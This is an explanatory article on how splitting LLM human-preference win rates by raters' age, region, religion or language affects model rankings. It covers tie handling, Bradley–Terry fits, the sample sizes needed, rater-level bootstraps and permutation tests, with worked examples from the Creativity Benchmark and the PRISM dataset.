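# Splitting human-preference win rates by the age, region, religion or language of the raters

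## What it means to split a win rate by who judged

Developers and researchers often compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking people, called raters, which of two answers they prefer. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its answer. Leaderboards rank models by win rate or by a score computed from the same votes, and most pool the votes of all raters. A split win rate uses only the votes of raters who share an age band, region, religion or language. If the models rank differently from one such group to the next, the pooled ranking depends on who voted.

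Only held-out judgments count here, meaning those that people make to evaluate a model and that its developers do not train it on. OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes an early attempt to check whether new raters would judge as the old ones did. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce its training data and run its main evaluations. It then hired a separate group from the same vendors who produced no training data. The training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the held-out contractors 77.3%. Even without a split by age or country, two raters from the same group disagreed about a quarter of the time.

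### From votes to a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects votes. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Other studies collect ratings and turn them into wins afterwards. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) combines ratings of 21 models by 1,500 people from 75 countries with a survey of who those people are. Up to four models answer a participant's opening prompt, and the participant rates each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software records the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hides the number so that participants do not anchor on earlier scores. To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues count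 the higher score as a win, with a threshold of five points for a tie.

The usual rule counts a tie as half a win for each side. A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of (50 + 10) / 100, or 60%. The rule does little harm until groups differ in how readily they call a tie. Suppose two groups both favour model A two to one whenever they choose, but one group never ties and the other ties in 40% of comparisons. A's win rate is then 67% in the decisive group and 60% in the hesitant one. That gap looks like a difference in taste, although it comes entirely from the ties. (It can't put the other model ahead, since half-wins only pull a result towards 50%.)

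Some statisticians give ties their own probability. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes Davidson's 1970 model, in which two chatbots with strengths a and b tie with probability v√(ab) / (a + b + v√(ab)), where v controls how common ties are. Ties become more likely as the two strengths get closer. Ameli and colleagues found that using a single v for all pairs gave errors above 10% on LMArena's ties, so they let v vary from pair to pair. The HUMAINE study, covered in a later section, adds group effects to Davidson's model.

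A plain win rate also ignores the opposition. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, averaging win rates treats every win alike, so a model that mostly meets weak opponents looks better than it is. LMArena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one strength score and derives every win probability from it:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If raters prefer model A to model B in 75% of comparisons, A's strength is three times B's. If they prefer B to model C in 60%, B's strength is 1.5 times C's. A's strength is then 4.5 times C's, so the formula predicts that A will beat C in 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%, of comparisons, even if nobody has compared the two. This works only if some chain of comparisons links every model to every other. Real votes never fit together this neatly, so the software calculates the strengths that make all the observed votes most probable.

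Leaderboards usually publish the logarithm of each model's strength. If x is this logarithm, the same formula becomes 1 / (1 + exp(x_B − x_A)). Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding 100 to every model's score changes no prediction. On the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and A would lead C by roughly 260 points.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater, which Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, identify as the main conceptual flaw of LMArena's method. They give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from a down to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In another, tastes vary in ten different ways, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce identical totals for every pair of models, so the Bradley–Terry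 ranking is the same for both, with a first and f last. That ranking is the reverse of what 40% of the first population prefer, but no statistic computed from the pooled pairwise totals can reveal this without a record of who cast which vote. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) similarly objects that a single fit treats differences between users as noise around a ranking that everyone shares.

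### How studies record the subgroup

The simplest way to learn which group a rater belongs to is to ask. PRISM's participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list suits every country. The researchers then sorted the answers into categories by hand. Self-description respects how raters see themselves, but the analyst still decides the boundaries between categories.

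A study can also set recruitment quotas. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, built HUMAINE from 22 demographic strata in Britain and the United States, which guarantees that no stratum is nearly empty. PRISM similarly matched its samples from those two countries to simplified census data on age, ethnicity and gender. Subgroups still overlap under quotas, since the same person may be Hispanic, under 35 and a Democrat. A split by age alone also reflects other differences between the young and old people in the sample.

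When raters were not asked about themselves, analysts use a proxy. LMArena's public data do not identify voters, so Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, group the votes by the language of the prompt. They also treat each vote as a separate user, though one person may have cast many. Prompt language is a weak proxy for who the rater is, because it depends on the question as much as on the rater. A Spanish-speaking programmer, for example, may well write to a chatbot in English.

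Recording each rater's subgroup is of little use if the study discards the individual votes. When several raters judge the same pair of answers, studies often keep only the majority verdict. Suppose six raters in ten prefer A's answer on every prompt. A's win rate is 100% if calculated from majority verdicts and 60% if calculated from individual votes. If the other four raters all come from one region, the majority verdicts omit that region's preference entirely. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend scoring against one rater at a time and averaging the scores wherever disagreement reflects valid differences of judgment. The paper is about classifiers, but its advice applies unchanged to win rates.

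### Harsh groups and groups with other favourites

Suppose raters under 35 give model A an average of 80 out of 100 and model B 70, while raters over 55 give them 60 and 50. The older group scores both models 20 points lower. This is a difference in level, and both groups still rank A first. Now suppose the older group gives A 60 and B 65. The gap between the groups is 20 points for A but only 5 for B. A gap that is larger for some models than for others is a group-by-model difference. Only this kind of difference can make two groups rank the models differently, and here the older group ranks B first.

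A group of harsh raters can't lower every model's win rate in paired votes. Each comparison produces exactly one win (or two half-wins for a tie), so win rates within any group must average 50% over all the comparisons. Harsh raters can lower every model's mean rating, however, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of mean ratings assumes that everyone uses the slider in the same way.

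Differences in level can still distort a pooled ranking if the groups rated different mixes of models. In the earlier example, both groups prefer A by ten points. But if 80% of A's ratings come from the harsh older group and 80% of B's from the lenient younger one, A averages 64 and B averages 66, so B leads overall. This is called Simpson's paradox. Assigning models to raters at random, as PRISM does, guards against it.

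### Two models, two groups

The group-by-model difference matters most in a preference reversal, where most raters in one group prefer A and most in the other prefer B. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Judgments | Prefer A | Prefer B | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 800 | 464 | 336 | 58% |
| Smaller group | 200 | 70 | 130 | 35% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 534 | 466 | 53.4% |

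A wins overall but loses clearly in the smaller group. If each group instead contributed 500 judgments, with the same preferences, A would get 290 votes from the originally larger group and 175 from the other, 465 in all, and B would win with 53.5%. The overall win rate is an average of the groups' win rates, weighted by each group's share of the judgments. Here, A stays ahead only while the originally larger group supplies more than about 65% of them.

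A pooled ranking always depends on a decision about how much each rater's vote counts, even if nobody made it deliberately. On an open website, that depends on who chooses to vote. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's arena, says that the users, their prompts and their self-selection all influence its data, and describes its leaderboard positions as "indicative rather than definitive". HUMAINE weights its strata to match the British and American censuses. This is defensible for a ranking meant to serve those two populations, but the weights have no special authority for any other.

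Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give a hypothetical example with three models. Among English speakers, model 1 beats each of the other two in 80% of comparisons. Among Spanish speakers, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, also by 80 to 20. If the two groups are pooled, model 3 beats model 1 when Spanish speakers cast more than half of the votes. Even if the votes are split by group, a Bradley–Terry fit would misrepresent the Spanish speakers. Their preferences run in a circle, so the fit would give all three models the same score and predict even contests, when each is actually 80 to 20.

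A group-by-model difference changes the ranking only if it exceeds the gap between two models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts who had judged the same pairs of answers from six models. Where each pool was unanimous, the two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, yet both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points, and four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were 2.5 points or more. Jha estimates that disturbances of the same size would displace at least one model on a ten-model leaderboard with probability 0.86, and would almost certainly do so on a twenty-model one. This is a single-author preprint, the extrapolation assumes evenly spaced models, and the pools differ in expertise, not in age or country. The arithmetic is still sound, and it is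 a reason for caution with rank shifts (the number of places a model moves between the overall ranking and a subgroup's), because a model on a crowded leaderboard can fall several places after a change in win rate that no user would notice.

### Three reasons why a ranking changes

A subgroup's ranking can differ from the overall one for three reasons, and a table of split win rates can't distinguish between them. The most obvious is that the subgroup's members have different preferences, so they choose differently when shown the same two answers.

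Win rates can differ between groups because the groups ask about different things, which is called prompt confounding. Suppose model A wins 70% of comparisons on programming questions and 40% on questions about relationships, whoever is judging. A group that asks about programming 80% of the time gives A a win rate of 64%, while a group that does so 20% of the time gives it 46%. The two groups rank A and its opponent in opposite orders, even though any two raters would have agreed about any given pair of answers. Kirk and colleagues illustrate the problem with men who ask more often about aliens, a subject on which GPT-4 might be weak. PRISM and LMArena both let raters choose their own prompts, so both can have this problem.

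The other is sampling noise. If ties are not allowed, 25 raters with no preference between two models will still produce a majority for one of them. With 21 models and a dozen subgroups, this can happen many times, and some of the results will look striking. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 participants left the order of PRISM's top ten models uncertain.

How to use a difference between subgroups depends on what explains it. If preferences differ, no single model suits everyone, and a subgroup's ranking is useful to its members. If the prompts differ, a ranking by topic would serve people better than a ranking by age or religion. If the difference is noise, a second sample will probably not reproduce it, and nobody should act on it.

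The cleanest way to rule out prompt confounding is to show every group the same material. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked large and deliberately varied pools of raters to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were safe. In the smaller part of the dataset, every rater judged the same 350 conversations, so a gap between groups there has to come from their judgment or from noise. DICES doesn't compare models, so it yields no win rate or ranking. But if the gap is wider for some kinds of conversation than for others, two models that produced those different kinds could swap places in a safety comparison when the raters change.

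## How many judgments a subgroup needs

A win rate calculated from a sample of votes is an estimate, and it can differ noticeably from the rate if the whole group voted. Of the three explanations for a changed ranking, noise is worth checking first because the check takes only arithmetic. If noise is enough to explain a difference, there is no need to attribute it to preferences or prompts.

### The margin of error

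Score a judgment 1 if the rater prefers model A and 0 if the rater prefers model B. If A's true win rate in the group is p, a single judgment has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent judgments divides that variance by n. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a win rate of 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.5/√n. The numerator shrinks slowly as the win rate moves away from 50% (at 70% it is 0.46), so 0.5 is accurate enough for most purposes. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, because about 95% of samples give an estimate within that distance of the true win rate.

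| Independent judgments | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | ±9.8 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 points |
| 1,600 | 1.25 points | ±2.5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many judgments. With 100 judgments, two models that raters like equally will often split 55% to 45%, and about one sample in twenty will put them further apart than 60% to 40%. Larger differences are less likely to be noise. In the previous section's invented two-group example, model A had a win rate of 35% in a group that supplied 200 judgments. The margin of error there is 6.6 points, so noise can't plausibly explain a win rate 15 points below 50%, provided the judgments are independent.

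Ties reduce the effective sample size. If raters call a tie in 30% of comparisons and each tie counts as half a win, model A's lead over 50% is 30% smaller than it would be with the same number of judgments and no ties, but the standard error is only 16% smaller. For deciding which model is ahead, 1,000 judgments with 300 ties are therefore about as useful as 700 without any.

### How large a difference a study can detect

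A margin of error describes an existing result, but planning a study requires knowing its statistical power, the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Such a test checks for a difference in either direction and falsely detects one 5% of the time when none exists.

Suppose A's true win rate in a subgroup is 50% plus an edge of δ. The test declares a difference when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true value sat exactly on that threshold, only half of all samples would cross it. For 80% of samples to cross, the true value has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, so δ must equal 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.8 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives

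n ≈ 1.96 / δ²

(The constant matches the earlier 1.96 only by coincidence.) Telling a win rate of 55% from one of 50% therefore takes about 780 judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the same formula for 90% power, where the constant rises to 2.63 and detecting the same five-point difference takes 1,051 judgments.

Comparing two subgroups takes more judgments, because both estimates are noisy. Their variances add, so with n judgments in each group, the standard error of the gap between their win rates is 0.5 × √(2/n). Detecting a gap of d then takes about 3.92/d² judgments in each group.

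| Difference to detect | One win rate against 50% | Gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 200 judgments | about 390 per group |
| 5 points | about 780 | about 1,570 per group |
| 2.5 points | about 3,140 | about 6,280 per group |

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that telling 50% from 57% takes 796 observations per condition, close to the 800 given by the formula above. The paper notes that its figure assumes independent observations and is only an approximate guide for its own design, which used repeated measurements.

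When the groups differ in size, the smaller one limits how small a gap can be detected, so recruiting more people from the larger group soon stops helping. Even if the larger group's win rate had no noise, the smaller group would still need about 200 judgments to reveal a ten-point gap and 780 to reveal a five-point one.

These figures are for a single pair of models. With 21 models there are 210 pairs, so a subgroup that casts 1,000 votes supplies about five per pair. Pooling each model's results against all the others gives about 95 comparisons per model, which still leaves a margin of error of about ten points on each model's win rate.

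Whether such margins are good enough depends on how close the models are. Lee examined 34 pairs of models from LMArena that had at least 200 decisive votes each. In the median pair, raters preferred one model 82% of the time, a preference that takes only 26 judgments to detect at 90% power. But in six pairs, raters preferred the winner 60% of the time or less, and the typical one of these would need about 500 judgments. A subgroup that casts a tenth of the votes would reach that number only when the site had collected 5,000 votes for the pair. The sample of pairs is small, and Lee notes that the best-sampled pairs tend to have clear winners, so close contests may be more common than six in 34.

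Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the edge before fixing the budget. In one of the paper's examples, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, and the formula gives a budget of about 730 judgments. But a pilot that small has a margin of error of 14 points, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 42% to 70%, and the budget calculated from it is little better than a guess. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference would matter to users and to budget enough judgments to detect it.

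### Why the number of raters matters more than the number of judgments

These formulas all assume that each judgment comes from a different person. But in most studies, each rater makes several judgments, and someone who likes model A's style on one prompt will probably like it on the next. Twenty judgments from one rater therefore contain less information than one judgment from each of twenty raters.

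The design effect is the factor by which this repetition inflates the variance. If each rater makes m judgments, it equals

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. To see where the formula comes from, add up one rater's m judgments. The variance of the total consists of m separate variances plus m(m − 1) covariances, each of them ρ times as large as a variance. Dividing by m, the variance that independent judgments would have, leaves 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is zero, repetition costs nothing. If ρ is one, everybody always votes the same way and each rater is worth a single judgment.

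Suppose 50 raters in a subgroup make 20 judgments each, and ρ is 0.1. This modest correlation arises when individual raters' win rates for A vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 16 points. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 1,000 judgments are equivalent to about 345 independent ones, and the margin of error is 5.3 points instead of 3.1. Asking each rater for another 20 judgments would raise the effective number only to about 410. More judgments from the same 50 raters could never raise it above 500, the number of raters divided by ρ. Adding the same 1,000 judgments by recruiting another 50 raters would raise it to 690.

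Uneven participation reduces the effective sample size further. Suppose that ten of the 50 raters make 80 judgments each and the other 40 make five each, so the total is still 1,000. In the formula, m should now be the average number of judgments per rater, with each rater weighted by their number of judgments. That average is 65, so the design effect is 7.4 and the sample is equivalent to only 135 independent judgments. Voluntary websites are likely to have this problem because their keenest visitors vote far more than the rest.

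Lee compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for correlation between votes and found practically no inflation in LMArena's data. But Lee grouped the votes by prompt, and few prompts recur on the site. The comparison doesn't measure how similar one person's votes are to each other.

Ignoring the correlation can produce many false findings. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) simulated studies of automatic summaries in which all the systems were equally good but individual annotators had their own favourites. Each study had 100 documents and three judgments per summary. When the same three annotators made all the judgments, standard tests found a "significant" difference between systems in about 40% of the simulations, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 8%. The paper also surveyed 95 human evaluations, of which only 26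 fully described how the judgments were divided among annotators, so readers of the rest could not tell how far to trust the results.

The simplest remedy is to treat each rater as one observation. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, does this in its power calculation. Its 34 participants each made several choices between a personalised response and an alternative. The paper calculates that about 32 people are enough to detect a preference of 74%. The observed preference was 62%, which would take about 136 people to detect by the formula above, so the paper presents the result as descriptive. Counting people is cautious, since several choices by one person contain more information than a single choice.

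Clustered standard errors are less wasteful. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the method for groups of related test questions, and it works the same way for judgments grouped by rater. For each pair of judgments by the same rater, the analyst multiplies their deviations from the overall mean and adds the product to the usual variance calculation. If a rater's judgments tend to deviate in the same direction, the products are positive and the standard error grows.

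### Resampling raters

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulating repetitions of the study from its own data, which is useful for quantities such as ranks that have no simple error formula. For a subgroup of 50 raters, the analyst draws 50 raters at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The sample includes all of a rater's judgments each time that rater is drawn. The analyst recalculates the win rates and ranks from this sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity gives its 95% confidence interval.

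Drawing individual judgments simulates a study in which a new person makes each judgment, so the intervals come out too narrow by a factor of the square root of the design effect. In the example of 50 raters with 20 judgments each, they would be only about 60% as wide as they should be.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how this shortcut affects significance tests. They created two artificial models from human ratings, one that reproduced the raters' answers and one with 30% of the answers randomly altered, and tested whether the first beat the second. On the 350-conversation part of DICES, which has 123 raters, a test of accuracy with 5,000 ratings gave a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no difference) of 0.045 when they kept each rater's ratings together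 in resampling. The p-value fell to 0.019 when they drew raters afresh for every conversation, which breaks the link between one person's ratings. In another dataset, where the same raters labelled batches of 20 social media comments, keeping the batches intact raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures.

A rater bootstrap can't make up for having too few raters. If a subgroup contains six raters, every resample is drawn from those same six, and the interval will usually be too narrow. This is a particular concern in datasets like DICES, where a small number of raters each supply many ratings.

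For a fixed budget, Pandita and colleagues recommend collecting more responses per item, while Steen and Markert found that one judgment per summary gives more power than several. Many of the measures that Pandita and colleagues use compare the whole spread of opinion on each item, which requires many responses per item. Steen and Markert want to estimate a system's average score, and repeated judgments of one summary add less to that estimate than judgments of new ones. A split win rate is also an average, so Steen and Markert's advice fits it better. But the groups have to judge the same material to rule out prompt confounding. A study can satisfy both requirements by showing each prompt to one rater from every group.

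### False alarms and exaggerated gaps

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for one test but not for a large table of tests. A study that compares 21 models in six regions, testing whether each model's win rate in each region differs from its win rate elsewhere, runs 126 tests. Even if region made no difference, about six would come out significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.8%. They aren't quite independent, because one model's win is another's loss, but the expected number of false alarms is the same. Petrova and colleagues included 28 models and 22 demographic strata in HUMAINE. Testing every combination would take 616 tests and produce about 31 false alarms if demographics made no difference.

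The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 126 tests, a difference has to reach about 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the number of judgments needed to detect a ten-point gap between two groups rises from about 390 per group to about 960. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is milder and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Naming one or two comparisons before collecting the data avoids most of the problem and requires no extra judgments. Readers also need to guard against false alarms, because scanning a table for its most striking number amounts to running all the tests.

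Significant results from small subgroups also exaggerate real differences. Suppose A's true win rate in a subgroup is 55% and the study has 100 judgments. An estimate must reach about 60% to be significant in A's favour, which at least doubles A's true lead over 50%. Only about 17% of such studies produce a significant result in A's favour, and the average estimate among them is between 62% and 63%. With 25 judgments, the typical significant result puts the winner about 24 points above 50%, nearly five times the true lead, and about 9% of significant results have the wrong winner.

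*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known account of these errors in language research. Its terms "Type M" (magnitude) and "Type S" (sign) come from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. In its opening example, 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study with 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a study with 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time. The paper also surveys human evaluations from the 2019 meeting of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Three people rated each item in 57% of the experiments, and 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer. With typical disagreement between raters, a study with three raters and 100 items had less than 80% power unless one system was better by at least a fifth of the rating scale.

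That survey predates today's chatbots, but later work on summaries reached a similar conclusion. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* that for systems of similar quality, 100 examples gave a statistical power of about 20% and 500 gave about 50%. Both papers consider undivided samples. Splitting 100 raters evenly among six regions leaves about 17 in each.

Simulation, which Card and colleagues recommend for planning a study, is still useful. The researcher assumes a true preference, generates thousands of artificial datasets from it, runs the intended test on each and counts how often the result is significant. For a study of subgroups, each artificial rater should get a personal preference that varies around the group's average, so that the simulation includes the design effect. The assumed preference should not come from the finished study's own result,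 because power calculated from the observed difference adds no information beyond the p-value.

Partial pooling reduces the exaggeration in existing estimates by pulling each subgroup's result towards the overall result, more strongly for subgroups with less data. HUMAINE uses this approach.

### Why ranks move more than win rates

Win rates change gradually as votes come in, but on a crowded leaderboard even a small change can easily make two neighbouring models swap ranks.

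Suppose 21 models have true win rates against the field of 40%, 41% and so on up to 60%, and a subgroup supplies 200 comparisons per model. Each win rate then has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two neighbours has a standard error of 5 points. Neighbours truly differ by only one point, so they come out in the wrong order about 42% of the time. A model in the middle of the table typically lands about three places from its true rank, even though the subgroup has the same preferences as everyone else. Getting two neighbours in the right order 95% of the time would take about 13,500 comparisons per model.

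Rank shifts also have no natural zero. Noise moves some models up and others down, but the average number of places moved is always positive, and it grows as the group gets smaller. The smallest group in a study will therefore tend to look the most distinctive. A fair test compares its rank shifts with those that a random group of the same size would have produced, and shuffling the labels provides these:

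1. Calculate the overall ranking and the subgroup's ranking, and record how many places each model moves. To summarise the whole table, take the average number of places moved.
2. List the raters with their group labels, one label per rater, and shuffle the labels at random. Every group keeps its number of raters, and every rater keeps all of their judgments.
3. Recalculate the subgroup's ranking from the raters who now carry its label, with the same software and settings, and record the shifts again.
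4. Repeat the shuffle and the recalculation at least 1,000 times.
5. Count the shuffles in which the shift is at least as large as the observed one. Add one to that count and to the number of shuffles, and divide. The result is the p-value.

Suppose a model falls six places among 40 raters over 55. If it moves six places or more in 180 of 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 181/1,001, or 0.18, and the fall could easily be noise. If it moves that far in only four shuffles, the p-value is 5/1,001, or 0.005, and the fall is unlikely to be noise.

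Shuffling copes with awkward features of the data that formulas handle badly, such as closely matched models and repeated judgments by the same people. It can also deal with multiple testing. For each shuffle, the analyst records only the largest shift of any model in any group. An observed shift that exceeds 95% of these maximum values is significant even after allowing for the whole table. (If group sizes vary a lot, each shift should first be measured against the usual shift for a group of that size, or the smallest group will supply nearly all the maximum values.)

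The labels must be shuffled among raters, not among judgments. Card and colleagues describe a closely related test for translation systems, which swaps the two systems' outputs on random sentences to see how large a difference chance can produce. When Steen and Markert applied this kind of test to individual judgments in their simulations, it gave false positives at the inflated rates described earlier, but it became reliable once they combined the judgments into independent units. If one group's members made many more judgments each than the others, the labels should be shuffled only among raters with similar numbers of judgments.

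A small p-value makes noise an unlikely explanation but does not rule out prompt confounding. A large p-value is only weak evidence that groups agree, because in a small subgroup even a strong difference in taste may produce shifts no larger than those in the shuffled groups.

### A worked example: the Creativity Benchmark

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) asked 678 people, most of them marketing and advertising professionals, to compare ideas that 16 language models had written for well-known brands. A Bradley–Terry fit to all 11,012 of their votes gives scores from 0.18 for DeepSeek Chat down to −0.27, so the top model would beat the bottom one in about 61% of comparisons.

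The appendix splits the scores by gender and reports n = 6,860 for men, n = 3,871 for women and n = 128 for non-binary respondents. These must be counts of votes, because they add up to 10,859 and only 678 people took part. The average participant cast about 16 votes, so at that rate the 128 votes from non-binary respondents would have come from about eight people.

The scores span 0.47 among men and 0.49 among women. Among non-binary respondents they span 1.7, from about 0.85 for Grok 3 Beta to about −0.85 for Mistral Large. But the 16 models form 120 pairs, and this group cast on average about one vote per pair. Taken at face value, its scores mean that Grok would beat Mistral in 85% of comparisons, a far stronger preference than any in the pooled results.

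The span that noise alone would produce depends on the standard error of each model's score. For evenly matched models, a model that takes part in c comparisons has a win rate with a standard error of 0.5/√c. The Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of one quarter at that point, so a small change in score changes the win probability by a quarter as much. Dividing the win rate's standard error by one quarter gives the standard error of the score, 2/√c. Each vote involves two of the 16 models, so c is the number of votes divided by eight.

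| Respondents | Votes | Comparisons per model | Standard error of a score | Span expected from noise alone | Observed span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,860 | about 858 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Women | 3,871 | about 484 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Non-binary | 128 | 16 | 0.50 | 1.77 | about 1.7 |

The expected spans rely on the fact that the highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below. With a standard error of 0.5, noise alone should produce highest and lowest scores of about ±0.88. The observed ones are about ±0.85, so the results look much like those we would expect if non-binary respondents had no preference between the 16 models. Bhat and colleagues also attribute the swings to sampling noise, and this calculation supports that explanation. The calculation overstates the precision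 of the data a little, because it ignores the design effect and any votes that were draws.

Among both men and women, the scores span a wider range than noise would produce, so some models probably are better liked than others. But either group's first place could easily change in a second sample. DeepSeek Chat leads by 0.10 among men and DeepSeek Reasoner leads by 0.02 among women, while the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 0.13.

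The small age groups have the same problem. GPT-4o leads among 18- to 24-year-olds (192 votes) and 65- to 74-year-olds (97 votes). This match may be chance, because the two groups would have the same favourite one time in sixteen even if all the models were equally good. By the same approximation, a group needs about 2,500 independent votes for an 80% chance of telling the best of the 16 models from the worst. At 16 votes per person, that would take more than 150 people, and more still if each person's votes are correlated.

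## PRISM: whether the ranking of 21 models changes with the rater's background

Kirk and colleagues believe that PRISM was the first dataset to link ratings of chatbots to a detailed survey of the raters. They also ranked the 21 models separately for different regions of the world, and some models moved up to seven places from their overall position. But the two largest moves were in regions with only about 50 and 100 raters.

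### Who took part and what they did

PRISM recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, between 22 November and 22 December 2023. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. All completed the survey, and 1,396 then had a total of 8,011 conversations with language models. The whole task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

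PRISM asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something that people around them would disagree on. For each opening prompt, the software picked four of the 21 models at random. It dropped any model that failed or took longer than 30 seconds, so the average prompt received about 3.75 answers. Participants rated these answers on the hidden 1–100 scale, then continued the conversation with only the highest-rated model. Later turns offered two answers from that one model, so only the opening turns help rank the models against each other.

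PRISM instructed every model to keep its answers to about 50 words so that long answers would not win because of their length. The models mostly did not comply, and their answers averaged 89 words.

Prolific has far more workers in some countries than in others, so the researchers ran 33 separate recruitment studies and capped most countries at 100 places. The exceptions were Britain and the United States, where Prolific supplied census-matched samples, planned at 300 people each. After two cyberattacks interrupted the study, Prolific refilled the abandoned places and many of the original participants then came back, so the samples grew to 386 people in the United States and 341 in Britain. The American sample still had too many white and middle-aged people. The researchers removed incomplete records and resampled to fit the census better, which left 230 Americans and 243 Britons. These samples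 matter most for the experiment in the next section, in which one group chooses the model for another.

### From slider positions to a ranking

Suppose a participant rates four answers 80, 72, 70 and 31, which gives six pairwise comparisons. With a tie threshold of five points, the answers rated 72 and 70 tie, and the higher-rated answer wins each of the other five comparisons. A rater who barely moves the slider therefore produces more ties.

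Kirk and colleagues turn these wins into a ranking with a method called Pairwise Rank Centrality, which works like a random walk. Imagine a walker standing on one model. At each step the walker picks another model at random, and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of comparisons between the two that the other model won. The walker soon leaves weak models and lingers on strong ones. After many steps, the share of time spent on each model settles down, and these shares are the scores. In symbols, if p_ij is the share of comparisons in which model j beat model i, and there are m models, the walker goes from i to j with probability

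P(i → j) = p_ij / (m − 1)

and the scores π are the values that one more step leaves unchanged.

In the first section's Bradley–Terry example, model A beat B in 75% of comparisons, B beat C in 60% and A beat C in about 82%. With these win rates, the walker spends 64% of the time on A, 21% on B and 14% on C. It moves from A to B (64% × 25%) as often as from B to A (21% × 75%), apart from rounding, and the same balance holds for the other pairs. The shares are in the ratio 4.5 to 1.5 to 1, the same as the Bradley–Terry strengths. The two methods agree whenever the votes fit the Bradley–Terry formula, but can disagree otherwise. The researchers also set a regularisation parameter of 1. In the usual form of the method, this adds an imaginary win to each side of every pair, so that a lucky streak in a few comparisons has less effect.

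Some participants lost count and departed from the planned two conversations of each type. The ranking therefore includes only people with equal numbers of all three types, which left 1,246 people and 6,669 conversations.

Cohere's Command had the highest average win rate in the full dataset, at 71%. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse than they did when the researchers applied the same method to Chatbot Arena votes, while smaller open models such as Zephyr 7B did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the prompts may explain this, since Arena users ask more about coding and other practical tasks, but they also mention the mix of people and their incentives. Formatting and refusals had some effect on the ratings, but such features together explained only 6% of the variation.

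PRISM ranks 21 models chosen in October 2023. Developers have long since replaced them, so the ranking is a poor guide to picking a model today, but PRISM still provides useful evidence on how much a ranking changes when the raters change.

### Three regional shifts and the people behind them

PRISM compares each region's ranking of the models with the overall ranking. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants from the United States than it did overall. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model, with seven billion parameters, ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, ranked seven places higher in Africa.

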